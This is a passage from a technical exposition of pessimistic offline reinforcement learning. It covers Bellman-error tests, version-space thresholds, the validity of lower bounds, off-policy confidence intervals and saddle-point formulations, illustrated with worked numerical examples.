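$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - r - \gamma f(s',\pi))^2\bigr]}_{\text{what the log shows}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\bigr]}_{\text{squared Bellman error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathcal{T}^\pi f - r - \gamma f(s',\pi))^2\bigr]}_{\text{noise in the target}}.$$

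In 1995, Baird proposed fixing this by drawing two independent next states from the same state and action and multiplying the two differences instead of squaring one. For $Q^\pi$ in the example, the product is 20.25 half the time and −20.25 otherwise, so it averages zero, as it should. The need for a second sample gives the "double-sampling problem" its name. A simulator can generate that sample, but a log records only one next state for each step, and in a large state space the same state and action may never occur again.

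### Subtracting the noise

The other way to remove the noise is to estimate it. The noise term is the smallest squared error that any function could achieve when predicting the target from $s$ and $a$, and the learner can approximate it by running a regression. Jiang and Xie trace this idea to a 2008 paper by Antos, Szepesvári and Munos. Xie and colleagues build their version space on it. Write $\hat L(g; f)$ for the average over the log of $(g(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi))^2$, where $g$ predicts and $f$ supplies the target. The score of $f$ for policy $\pi$ is

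$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(f,\pi) = \hat L(f; f) - \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \hat L(g; f),$$

and $f$ stays in the policy's version space if the score is at most $\varepsilon$.

In the example, the best predictor of $f$'s targets gives 6.3 at treatment, 10 when the patient is well and 0 when ill. Its average squared error is 3.645. Subtracting this leaves $7.645 - 3.645 = 4$, which is the average squared Bellman error of $f$. The Bellman error is 4 in the ill state, which makes up a quarter of the log, and zero elsewhere. For $Q^\pi$, the best predictor is $Q^\pi$ itself, so the score is $10.125 - 10.125 = 0$.

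This calculation assumed that the class $\mathcal{F}$ contains the best predictor, $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained only $Q^\pi$ and $f$, the smallest available error would be 5.265, achieved by $Q^\pi$. The score of $f$ would then fall to 2.38, and a threshold of 3 would not reject it. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is in $\mathcal{F}$ for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. Adding the function with values 6.3, 10 and 0 makes the example class complete, because applying the operator to that function gives $Q^\pi$.

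A learner can lose completeness by enlarging its class. A class containing only $Q^\pi$ is complete, adding $f$ breaks completeness, and adding a third function restores it. Jiang and Xie point out that a poor fit therefore doesn't justify enlarging the class, as it would in most of statistics, where a larger class can only approximate the truth better. This makes it hard to choose, for example, the size of a neural network.

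Completeness is guaranteed in some problems, such as linear Markov decision processes, where the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. The Bellman operator then maps every function to a linear one, so the class of all linear functions is complete. A learner can also use a second, larger class for the regression, provided it contains $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ for every candidate $f$.

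If the class contains the true function $Q^\pi$, the score of $Q^\pi$ stays close to zero even without completeness, because $\mathcal{T}^\pi Q^\pi = Q^\pi$ and so the best predictor of its targets is also in the class. Completeness adds the power to reject false functions, which affects how tight the lower bound is.

### A threshold for value functions

With a finite log, even $Q^\pi$ usually gets a positive score, because some other function in the class fits the noise slightly better. Xie and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the best approximation to $Q^\pi$ survives for every policy in the class $\Pi$ if the threshold is

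$$\varepsilon = \frac{139\,V_{\max}^2 \log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n} + 39\,\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}.$$

The term $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ measures misspecification. Whichever candidate policy is evaluated, it is an upper bound on the squared Bellman error of the best function in $\mathcal{F}$, averaged over the states and actions of any candidate policy. It is zero if $\mathcal{F}$ contains every $Q^\pi$.

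Take $V_{\max} = 10$, $|\mathcal{F}||\Pi| = 10^6$, $\delta = 0.05$, a million logged steps and no misspecification. The logarithm is $\log(2 \times 10^7) \approx 16.8$, so the threshold is

$$\frac{139 \times 100 \times 16.8}{10^6} \approx 0.23.$$

The size of the classes has little effect on the threshold because it enters through a logarithm. With $10^{12}$ combinations of functions and policies instead of $10^6$, the threshold would be 0.43. The amount of data matters much more. With 10,000 steps the threshold is 23, and below about 2,300 steps it exceeds $V_{\max}^2 = 100$. No score can be higher than that, so the test then removes nothing. The constant 139 comes from a chain of worst-case inequalities. A lower threshold may well keep the true hypothesis in practice, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

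A score only estimates Bellman error, so a surviving function's true error can be larger than the estimate. Under completeness, Xie and colleagues bound the root-mean-square Bellman error of every surviving function by $V_{\max}\sqrt{231\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)/n} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With the same numbers, the bound is about $0.62 + 0.48 = 1.1$, on a scale where values run from 0 to 10.

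Misspecification can easily account for most of the threshold. If $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ is 0.01, the second term is 0.39, which is larger than the statistical term and does not shrink as the log grows. Setting the threshold also requires a value for $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$, which cannot be read directly from the log. A value that is too low can exclude even the best available approximation to $Q^\pi$, and one that is too high loosens every lower bound. Xie and colleagues describe this requirement as common to version-space algorithms and leave the case of an unknown $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ to future work.

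### Weighted average errors

Double sampling is a problem only because the test squares each difference before averaging. Without the square, the noise averages out. In the treatment example, the differences under $Q^\pi$ are −4.5 and 4.5, which average to zero, while $f$'s error of 4 in the ill state remains.

However, real errors can also cancel. Suppose a problem has one step and two actions that appear equally often in the log. A function that rates the first action 4 too high and the second 4 too low has an average error of zero, although it overrates the policy that always takes the first action by 4. The learner can detect this error by reweighting the log. With a weight of 2 on the first action and 0 on the second, the average error is 4.

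The third test therefore uses a class $\mathcal{W}$ of weight functions and requires the weighted average to be small for all of them:

$$\max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')} w(s,a)\bigl(f(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\bigr)\right| \leq \alpha.$$

The most useful weight for a policy is its density ratio, $w^\pi(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, whose largest value is the concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$. Weighting the log by this ratio makes it resemble the states and actions that the policy would visit, where Bellman errors translate directly into errors in the policy's value. In the two-action problem, the weights 2 and 0 are the density ratio of the policy that always takes the first action. The learner generally does not know the density ratio, so it tries every weight function in a class that may contain the ratio. $Q^\pi$ has zero Bellman error everywhere, so its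 expected weighted error is zero however many weight functions are tried. But with more of them, a large error is more likely to arise by chance under at least one, so the threshold has to be higher.

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, apply the test to problems with a fixed number of steps $H$ and rewards between 0 and 1. They look for $Q^\star$, the action-value function of the optimal policy, so the target for each $f$ uses the action that $f$ itself rates highest in the next state. They run the test separately at each step and keep a function only if it passes every time. To estimate the optimal policy's value to within $\epsilon$, they set $\alpha = \epsilon/(2H)$ and need at least

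$$\frac{8C^2H^5\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{W}|H/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

logged steps in total, where $C$ is the largest weight in the class. This result requires $\mathcal{F}$ to contain $Q^\star$ and $\mathcal{W}$ to contain the optimal policy's density ratio, but it does not require Bellman completeness.

If the log has $n$ entries for each of the $H$ steps, solving for the threshold gives $\alpha = CH\sqrt{2\log(2|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{W}|H/\delta)/n}$. For $C = 5$, $H = 10$, $|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{W}| = 10^6$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a million entries per step, $\alpha$ is about 0.31. This threshold falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The threshold of Xie and colleagues falls as $1/n$, but it applies to a squared error, so the corresponding threshold on the error itself also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

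Large weights in $\mathcal{W}$ can expose errors in rarely logged states, but they also magnify the noise in those few observations. Zhou's *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* makes this tradeoff adjustable. At the lower level, the learner forms the set of functions that pass the weighted test for a given policy and finds the lowest value in that set. At the upper level, it chooses the policy for which this lowest value is greatest.

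The lower level uses only weight functions whose average penalty is within a limit $\tilde\sigma_n$ set by the user. The penalty is zero for a weight of 1 and grows as the weight moves away from 1. With a penalty of $(w-1)^2$, the weights 2 and 0 in the two-action problem have an average penalty of 1. A limit of 0.25 would allow only 1.5 and 0.5, which detect an average error of 2 instead of 4. A stricter limit makes the tests fewer and weaker, so more hypotheses survive and the learner is more pessimistic. Zhou therefore recommends a low limit for risk-averse users.

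Zhou's threshold for the weighted error also falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from logarithmic factors and misspecification. The method requires the function class to contain $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy, but the weight class need not contain the true density ratios. If the weights are poor, the test keeps false functions that better weights would have removed.

### The cost of a large policy class

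The threshold of Xie and colleagues contains $|\Pi|$, the number of candidate policies, because the Bellman target $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$ depends on the policy, so each policy needs its own test. A model's likelihood does not depend on any policy, so one test per model is enough for all policies.

Each test could reject the true function by chance. To keep the total probability of failure below $\delta$, the proof allows each policy a failure probability of only $\delta/|\Pi|$, which adds $\log|\Pi|$ to the logarithm in the threshold.

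The earlier threshold of 0.23 could correspond to 1,000 functions and 1,000 policies. If the learner instead considers every policy that assigns one of two actions to each state, 100 states give $2^{100}$ policies, and the threshold rises to 1.1. With 10,000 states it reaches 96, which makes the test almost useless because the maximum score is 100.

Structure in the function and policy classes can reduce the effect of their size. For functions linear in $d$ features and policies that favour actions according to a linear score, Xie and colleagues replace the count of functions and policies with a term proportional to $d$, up to logarithmic factors. Chen and Jiang don't need a separate policy class, because each function in $\mathcal{F}$ determines its own policy and only one true function, $Q^\star$, must pass the test.

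Uehara and Sun checked whether a learner with a good class of models could test value functions without a $\log|\Pi|$ term in its guarantee. They converted the models into a class of value functions and a second class for the regression, which together satisfy the assumptions of Xie and colleagues' method. The guarantee still contained $\log|\Pi|$.

Testing models takes more data when the learner has to consider more transition models. Without prior knowledge of the transitions, the class contains every possible table of transition probabilities, and Uehara and Sun's threshold grows with $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions. For 100 states and two actions, this factor is 20,000, while the logarithm of the number of policies is only 69 and an action-value function is a table of 200 numbers. Testing models therefore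 saves data only when the learner can describe the environment with a much smaller class than the set of all transition tables.

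## When the minimum is a valid lower bound

A policy's pessimistic lower bound cannot exceed its true value if the true hypothesis is in the version space. Jiang and Xie use this argument for action-value functions. For it to apply to a real log and a real program, four things must be true:

1. The hypothesis class contains $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy or, if the hypotheses are models, it contains the true model.
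2. The log comes from the sampling process that the theory assumes, usually independent draws from one unchanging environment.
3. The threshold is high enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the test keeps the truth for all candidate policies at once.
4. The program finds the actual minimum.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $J^-(\pi) \leq J(\pi)$ for every candidate policy. The probability is over the draw of the log. If $\delta = 0.05$, the bound may be too high for some policy in up to one log in twenty, and the learner may be unable to tell when it has such a log.

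### Choosing a policy by its bound

The test has to keep the truth for all policies at once because the learner compares the bounds and picks the highest. Suppose 100 policies are all worth zero, and the learner estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. Subtracting 1.64 from an estimate gives a lower bound that is valid 95% of the time for any one policy. But the highest of the 100 bounds comes from the estimate with the largest upward error. It averages about 0.86 and is above zero, and therefore invalid, in 99.4% of cases.

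If the learner instead allows each policy a failure probability of $0.05/100$, it has to subtract 3.29. The highest bound then averages −0.78, and the chance that any of the 100 bounds is above zero is just under 5%. The $\log|\Pi|$ in the threshold of Xie and colleagues makes the same correction for the number of policies. Their guarantee therefore covers a policy that the learner finds by maximising the bound, but not one outside $\Pi$, such as a policy that an engineer adjusts by hand afterwards.

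### A class without the truth

Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true model. The learner cannot confirm it from the log. Suppose a hospital has tried a drug at doses 1 and 2, and its log shows recovery rates of 0.3 and 0.5, each accurate to within 0.01. The learner wants a lower bound on the recovery rate at dose 4, and its class contains only models in which the rate is linear in the dose. A line through rates $r_1$ at dose 1 and $r_2$ at dose 2 reaches $3r_2 - 2r_1$ at dose 4, so the lowest prediction consistent with the log is $3 \times 0.49 - 2 \times 0.31 = 0.85$.

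If dose 4 is toxic and the true rate is 0.1, this bound is far too high. More data would make it worse by bringing it closer to 0.9. A class that also allowed curved relationships would contain models that fit doses 1 and 2 equally well and predict 0 at dose 4, so the bound would be 0, which is valid but useless. The logged data are equally likely whether or not dose 4 is toxic, so only outside knowledge can justify assuming a straight line.

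Logged data can sometimes show that a model class is wrong. If the log included data on dose 4, no line would fit all three rates. But a test that compares each model with the best one in the class, such as Uehara and Sun's likelihood test, always keeps at least one model, so it can't reveal the error through an empty version space. Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, say their own realizability conditions can't be verified and warn against using the resulting intervals as they stand in applications.

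Realizability is sufficient but not necessary for a valid bound. The bound for a policy is valid whenever some surviving hypothesis gives that policy a value no higher than its true value.

If the class contains only an approximation to $Q^\pi$, the bound can exceed the true value by a limited amount. The limit follows from an exact formula for the error that a function $f$ makes about a policy's value:

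$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\bigl[f(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}^\pi f)(s,a)\bigr].$$

The error is the average Bellman error over the states and actions that the policy visits, multiplied by the effective horizon. Xie and colleagues set their threshold high enough to keep a function whose mean squared Bellman error there is at most $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$. Its average Bellman error is then at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}}$, so

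$$J^-(\pi) \leq J(\pi) + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}} = 0.01$, the bound can be too high by 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. This can happen with $f = Q^\pi + 1$, which overrates the policy by 1 even though its Bellman error is only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ everywhere. A learner that knows $\varepsilon_{\mathcal{F}}$ can subtract 1 to get a valid bound, and this correction stays the same however long the log is.

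### Dependent samples and hidden confounders

Even if the class contains the true model, the test can reject it when the log does not come from the assumed process, often because steps from the same trajectory depend on each other. Take the five models of recovery from the likelihood test, with a true recovery probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 4.6. With 100 independent patients, the test rejects the true model about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the log records each patient ten times, always with the same outcome. The program counts 1,000 observations, all the differences in log-likelihood become ten times as large, and the test rejects the true model about 19% of the time, exceeding the theoretical limit of 5%.

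Real trajectories are rarely this repetitive. In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) assume independent tuples but say that their results may extend to fast-mixing environments, in which the state soon becomes almost independent of the starting state. Another solution is to draw one random step from each of many independent trajectories, but this discards most of the data.

Hidden confounders are harder to deal with. A confounder influences both the logged action and its result, and it is hidden if the log does not record it. Suppose half of patients have a mild form of an illness and half have a severe form. Doctors can see the difference and give a drug only to mild cases, but the log leaves out severity. With the drug, 90% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover, so if everyone were treated, 60% would recover.

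Among the treated patients in the log, however, the rate is about 0.9. With 10,000 of them and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of about 0.89. The class may well contain the correct hypothesis, a rate of 0.6, but the test removes it, and a longer log makes its removal more certain. Jiang and Xie note that evaluating policies from such data requires techniques from causal inference. Jiang and Huang list confounding among the problems researchers must solve before anyone can readily deploy intervals like theirs.

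### Stopping the minimisation early

A search that stops early returns a number above the true minimum, which can make the bound invalid. Suppose the best-fitting function gives a policy the value 9, the lowest surviving value is 4, and the policy is really worth 5. The search starts from the best fit, and each step halves the distance to the minimum:

$$9 \;\to\; 6.5 \;\to\; 5.25 \;\to\; 4.63 \;\to\; \cdots$$

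After two steps, the program would report a lower bound of 5.25 for a policy whose true value is 5. One more step gives a valid bound, but the learner does not know the true value and cannot tell when it is safe to stop. A search stuck in a local minimum has the same problem and may look finished.

Whether an algorithm can find the minimum depends on the function class. Jiang and Xie describe a version of the problem that penalises Bellman error instead of imposing a threshold. For functions linear in known features, this version is a convex quadratic programme, so standard solvers can find its global minimum. Jiang and Xie consider the problem much less tractable for neural networks.

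Some incomplete searches leave the lower bound valid. If the program misses the best predictor when it estimates the noise term in Xie and colleagues' score, the scores come out too low and the test keeps functions that it should reject. Keeping these extra functions can only loosen the bound.

### Validity and tightness

If rewards are never negative, zero is a valid lower bound for every policy, but it doesn't help the learner choose between them. The bound must also be tight for at least one good policy. As in the bandit, if the bound for the chosen policy is valid, the loss relative to a comparator is at most the gap between the comparator's true value and its lower bound. The bound has to be valid for every policy because any of them might be chosen, but it has to be tight only for the comparator.

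The main theorem that Jiang and Xie prove for this method has the same asymmetry. It requires the class to contain $Q^\pi$ for every candidate policy. Only the comparator needs good coverage by the log and Bellman completeness, which allows the test to reject false functions. If completeness fails for some other policy, that policy's bound may be far too low and the learner may not select it, but the guarantee relative to the comparator still holds.

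An invalid bound is much more harmful. If one policy out of a thousand has a bound that is far too high, maximising the bound will probably select that policy. It therefore makes sense to choose a class that is too large rather than too small, as far as completeness and the amount of data allow.

### Certifying a single policy

Sometimes there is only one policy to assess. A hospital may have a new dosing rule and want a lower bound on its performance before using it. Computing such a bound from logged data is called high-confidence off-policy evaluation. Because the policy is fixed before anyone looks at the log, the threshold needs no $\log|\Pi|$ term.

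In 2015, Thomas and colleagues computed such bounds by applying a concentration inequality to importance-weighted trajectories. Their method needs no class of value functions, so realizability is not an issue, but it requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The bounds can also be extremely loose. In the coin-toss example with twenty steps, one trajectory can have a weight of about a million. The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the observed variance and the largest possible value. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, applying it directly to 10,000 trajectories typically gives a lower bound of about −900.

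Jiang and Huang avoid these products by combining a value function $f$ with a weight function $w$:

$$L(w,f) = J_f(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[w(s,a)\,(r + \gamma f(s',\pi) - f(s,a))\bigr].$$

The first term is the value that $f$ gives the policy, and the second uses the logged data to correct it. Only one of $f$ and $w$ has to be correct for $L$ to equal $J(\pi)$. If $f = Q^\pi$, the correction averages zero under any weights. If $w$ is the policy's density ratio $w^\pi$, the correction exactly cancels the error in $f$.

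The method computes $\max_w \min_f L$ and $\min_w \max_f L$ over the two classes. The smaller number is the lower end of the interval and the larger is the upper end. Jiang and Huang prove that for convex classes, ignoring sampling error, the interval is valid if either class contains the truth and tight if both do.

In a one-step example, the policy always takes an action that makes up half the log and has a mean reward of 0.6. Let $v$ be the value that $f$ gives this action and $u$ its weight; all other actions have weight zero. Then $L = v + \frac{u}{2}(0.6 - v)$, and the correct choices are $v = 0.6$ and $u = 2$.

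| Values $v$ in the class | Weights $u$ in the class | $\max_w \min_f L$ | $\min_w \max_f L$ | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Exactly 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Exactly 0.8 (wrong) |

When only the value class is wrong, the two numbers swap places, so the user can tell which class is wrong. When both classes are wrong, the interval in this example shrinks to a single incorrect value, so narrowness is not evidence that an interval is valid.

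This formulation also makes early stopping safer. If the value class contains $Q^\pi$, then $\min_f L(w,f)$ is a valid lower bound for any weight function $w$, so the program can stop searching for better weights at any time, as long as it solves the minimisation over $f$ exactly. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (2021) gives this as the advantage of its dual bound. The primal bound, which optimises directly over value functions, requires a global optimum, though the dual bound can be slightly looser than the primal.

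CoinDICE varies the weights on the logged tuples instead of varying the hypotheses. It considers every weighting that stays close to equal weights and reports the lowest and highest policy values. Suppose 60 of 100 patients recover, and we measure closeness by the squared difference from equal weights. The 95% interval for the recovery rate is then 0.50 to 0.70, compared with 0.46 to 0.74 from Hoeffding's inequality.

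The narrower interval relies on an approximation that becomes exact only as the log grows. If all of 10 patients recover, no reweighting can introduce a failure, so the interval contains only the value 1. With a true recovery rate of 0.9, this happens 35% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample result. Their method has a realizability condition too, because it represents $Q^\pi$ through a set of features. If the features are inadequate, the resulting error can only raise the computed value, which may make the lower bound invalid. In their main analysis, they assume this error is zero.

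In experiments on several benchmarks, Dai and colleagues found that their intervals were narrower than those of existing methods and contained the true value at a rate closer to the intended one. *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* reports that importance-sampling bounds were much wider than its own. Asymptotic methods such as the bootstrap, which recomputes an estimate on random resamples of the log, gave narrower intervals, but in many cases these missed the true value more often than they should.

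Jiang and Huang tested their interval on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. As they enlarged the value network, the two ends of the interval swapped places, as the theory predicts. With small samples, the interval often missed the true value because the method does not account for sampling error. After they bootstrapped the interval, it contained the true value every time and was only moderately wider. The bootstrap may have worked better here because it widened an interval that already allowed for errors in the function classes. Success on one simulated task is still weak support for using the bootstrapped interval as a safety guarantee, since resampling cannot add outcomes missing from the log.

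## Maximising the lower bound as a saddle-point problem

Once every policy has a lower bound, the learner picks the policy whose bound is highest. Writing the bound out gives a maximum over policies of a minimum over hypotheses:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} J^-(\pi) = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \min_{\hat J \in \mathcal{J}} \hat J(\pi).$$

Li and colleagues call maximising the lower bound a saddle-point problem. A saddle point pairs a policy with a surviving hypothesis such that no other policy does better under that hypothesis, and no other surviving hypothesis gives that policy a lower value. Such a pair doesn't always exist, but the learner can maximise its lower bound without one.

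### A game with a leader and a follower

We can read the formula as a game in which the learner commits to a policy, and an opponent who has seen the policy picks the surviving hypothesis that gives it the lowest value. The opponent is only a way of describing the minimisation, not a real adversary in the environment.

Economists call a game with this order of play a Stackelberg game. The player who moves first is the leader and the other is the follower. If the leader chooses $x$ and the follower chooses $y$, with payoffs $g(x,y)$ and $h(x,y)$, the leader solves

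$$\max_x\; g(x, y_x) \quad \text{where} \quad y_x \in \arg\max_y\; h(x,y).$$

The game is zero-sum if $h = -g$. Maximising the minimum over a version space is a zero-sum game because the leader's payoff is $\hat J(\pi)$ and the follower's is $-\hat J(\pi)$.

*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) needs the more general definition. Its follower minimises the policy's value plus $\beta$ times the squared Bellman error, instead of discarding functions whose Bellman error exceeds a threshold. The leader maximises the value alone. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the class has two functions. The true one gives the policy a value of 5 and has no Bellman error, and a false one gives it a value of 3 with a squared error of 1. The follower compares $5 + 0$ with $3 + 1$ and picks the false function, so the leader's payoff is 3. If the game were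 zero-sum, the leader's payoff would include the penalty and equal 4.

Both numbers are valid lower bounds on 5. The follower's minimum cannot exceed the total for the true function, which is just the policy's true value, and leaving out the penalty can only lower the result. (Cheng and colleagues measure value relative to the behaviour policy, but the argument is the same.)

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the same kind of game. It proves that, under a condition on the function class, a game over step-by-step value functions is equivalent to one in which the opponent chooses rewards for whole trajectories.

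### Why the order of play matters

In a zero-sum game, moving second is never a disadvantage. If the opponent had to name its hypothesis first, the learner could choose the best policy for that hypothesis, so

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\hat J}\hat J(\pi) \;\leq\; \min_{\hat J}\max_{\pi}\hat J(\pi).$$

This inequality, called weak duality, holds for any sets of policies and hypotheses. Strong duality means the two sides are equal. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that, for compact sets of transition models, strong duality holds exactly when a saddle point exists.

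In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, the pair (A, M2) is a saddle point. Under M2, switching from A to B or C lowers the value from 4.8 to 4.5 or 2.0. With A fixed, switching from M2 to M1 or M3 raises it to 5.0 or 5.2. The best value that any policy achieves is 9.0 under M1, 4.8 under M2 and 7.0 under M3, so an opponent moving first would choose M2 and limit the learner to 4.8, which is also the highest lower bound. The pessimistic policy, A, is also the best policy under M2, one of the environments that the data allow.

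The next example has no saddle point. Two models survive, and each of the two policies works under only one of them.

| | Value under N1 | Value under N2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy D | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy E | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The learner can guarantee only 0 if it moves first, but can always earn 1 if the opponent moves first. Solving the problem in the wrong order is therefore dangerous, because the learner might choose D as the best answer to N1, report a guarantee of 1, and earn nothing because N2 is true.

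The learner can also choose between the policies at random before it starts, following D with probability $w$ and E otherwise. Its expected value is then $w$ under N1 and $1-w$ under N2. The smaller of these is largest at $w = 1/2$, so an even mixture raises the guarantee from 0 to 0.5.

Mixing helps here because no model consistent with the data makes both policies bad at once. It would not have helped in the three-armed bandit, where separate confidence intervals allow all the arms to be at their lower ends together, and an average of the lower ends cannot exceed the highest one. A mixture of A, B and C also cannot guarantee more than 4.8, because no policy earns more than that under M2.

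With D and E, the two orders of play still give different values when the learner can mix, because a learner that knows the model before choosing earns 1. Both orders give 0.5 once the opponent may also toss a coin between N1 and N2. Letting the opponent do this doesn't reduce what the learner can guarantee when it moves first, because an average of two values is never below the smaller one.

The order can also become unclear during training, when a program adjusts the policy and the hypothesis in turn. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. A program that optimises the opponent fully before each policy update is solving a Stackelberg game. If it updates both at the same rate, it is solving a game with simultaneous moves, which can have a different solution. In the example with D and E, a program that alternates best responses cycles endlessly from D to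 N2 to E to N1 and back to D.

### When the two orders agree

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two orders give the same value in every finite zero-sum game if both sides can randomise. Maurice Sion's 1958 theorem covers continuous choices. It requires the sets of policies and hypotheses to be convex, meaning that each contains every weighted average of its members, and at least one of them to be compact. The value must also meet some continuity conditions. Under any fixed hypothesis, an average of two policies must do at least as well as the worse of the two, and for any fixed policy, an average of two hypotheses must not give a value above the higher of the two.

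The value of a policy in a multi-step problem can violate the condition on policies. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by steering left twice or right twice, and earns 1 if it passes. The always-left and always-right policies both earn 1. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that steers left or right with equal probability at each step, so it passes only half the time.

The problem disappears if the car tosses one coin at the start and sticks to the result. Jiang and Xie call this a trajectory-level mixture. Its value is the average of the values of the policies in it, so von Neumann's theorem applies to any finite collection of policies and hypotheses. However, the agent has to remember the toss, so the mixture is generally not a policy that depends only on the current state. The practical algorithm of Xie and colleagues returns such a mixture.

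The hypothesis class may also fail to be convex. Averaging two linear functions gives another linear function, but a class of fixed-size neural networks is usually not convex, because the average of two networks is generally not a network of the same size. The theorems therefore do not apply directly to such a class.

Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use functions that are linear in known features, which makes the opponent's problem a convex programme. The opponent looks for the worst shift in the functions' weights at each time step, and it may shift them further in directions that the log covers poorly.

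That result concerns the minimisation for one policy and does not settle whether the two orders agree. Minimax theorems assume that the set of hypotheses is the same for every policy, but Zanette and colleagues, like Xie and colleagues, use a different set for each policy.

We can restore a fixed set by letting the opponent choose a whole performance function, made up of one surviving function per policy. The worst choice for the learner is $J^-$, and the learner's best response to it is the policy with the highest lower bound. Maximising and minimising therefore give the same value in either order, although there may be no environment whose performance function is $J^-$.

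### The loss relative to a comparator

The learner's main guarantee does not depend on a saddle point. The argument from the bandit carries over to any comparator $\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}$ in the policy class. Adding and subtracting the lower bounds of the comparator and the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) ={}& \bigl[J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J^-(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})\bigr] \\
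&+ \bigl[J^-(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J^-(\hat\pi)\bigr] \\
&+ \bigl[J^-(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\bigr].
\end{aligned}
$$

The middle bracket is at most zero because no policy has a higher lower bound than $\hat\pi$. The last bracket is at most zero because the lower bound of $\hat\pi$ does not exceed its true value. Dropping both leaves

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}) - J^-(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}}).$$

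In the example with four models, M3 is the truth and the learner picks A.

| Comparator | True value | Lower bound | Most that the learner can lose | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 7.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.2 |

For B, the three brackets are 2.5, −0.3 and −0.4, which add up to the actual loss of 1.8. The negative loss for C means the learner does better than C.

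The same calculation applies to a learner that relies on the best-fitting model, M1, if we replace each lower bound with the value under M1. This learner picks C, so with B as the comparator the brackets become $7.0 - 6.0 = 1.0$, $6.0 - 9.0 = -3.0$ and $9.0 - 0.0 = 9.0$. The loss is 7.0, mainly because M1 overestimates the value of C by 9.0. For a pessimistic learner with valid bounds, the last bracket can never be positive, however little data there is on the chosen policy.

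The bound depends only on how much the learner underrates the comparator, which in turn depends on how well the log covers the comparator. Uncertainty about other policies does not affect it. If another surviving model gave C a value of 500 but agreed with M1 about A and B, the learner would still choose A with the same guarantee.

The inequality also applies when the optimisation is imperfect. Xie and colleagues note that searching the whole policy class for the highest lower bound is computationally intractable. If a program returns a policy whose bound is $\eta$ below the highest, the middle bracket is at most $\eta$, so the possible loss grows by at most $\eta$. This allowance covers only the search over policies. If the program reports a number above the chosen policy's true value, the last bracket becomes positive too.

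A learner cannot compute the right-hand side exactly because it does not know $J(\pi_{\mathrm{cp}})$. With a single set of models, it can instead use B's largest lead over A in any surviving model. That lead is 1.8, a tighter bound than the 2.5 from the inequality.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Operations researchers have studied the same kind of problem since the 1970s as robust Markov decision processes. They are given a set of transition models, called the uncertainty set, and look for the policy with the highest worst-case value. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning also have to build the set from logged data, show that it probably contains the true model, and work out how the loss depends on the data.

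The boundary is not sharp, because researchers often build uncertainty sets from data too. Grand-Clément describes sets of models close to the transition frequencies in a historical dataset. One of his exercises is to show that if the set contains the true model with a given probability, the chosen policy achieves at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. This is the validity argument for version spaces in different terms.

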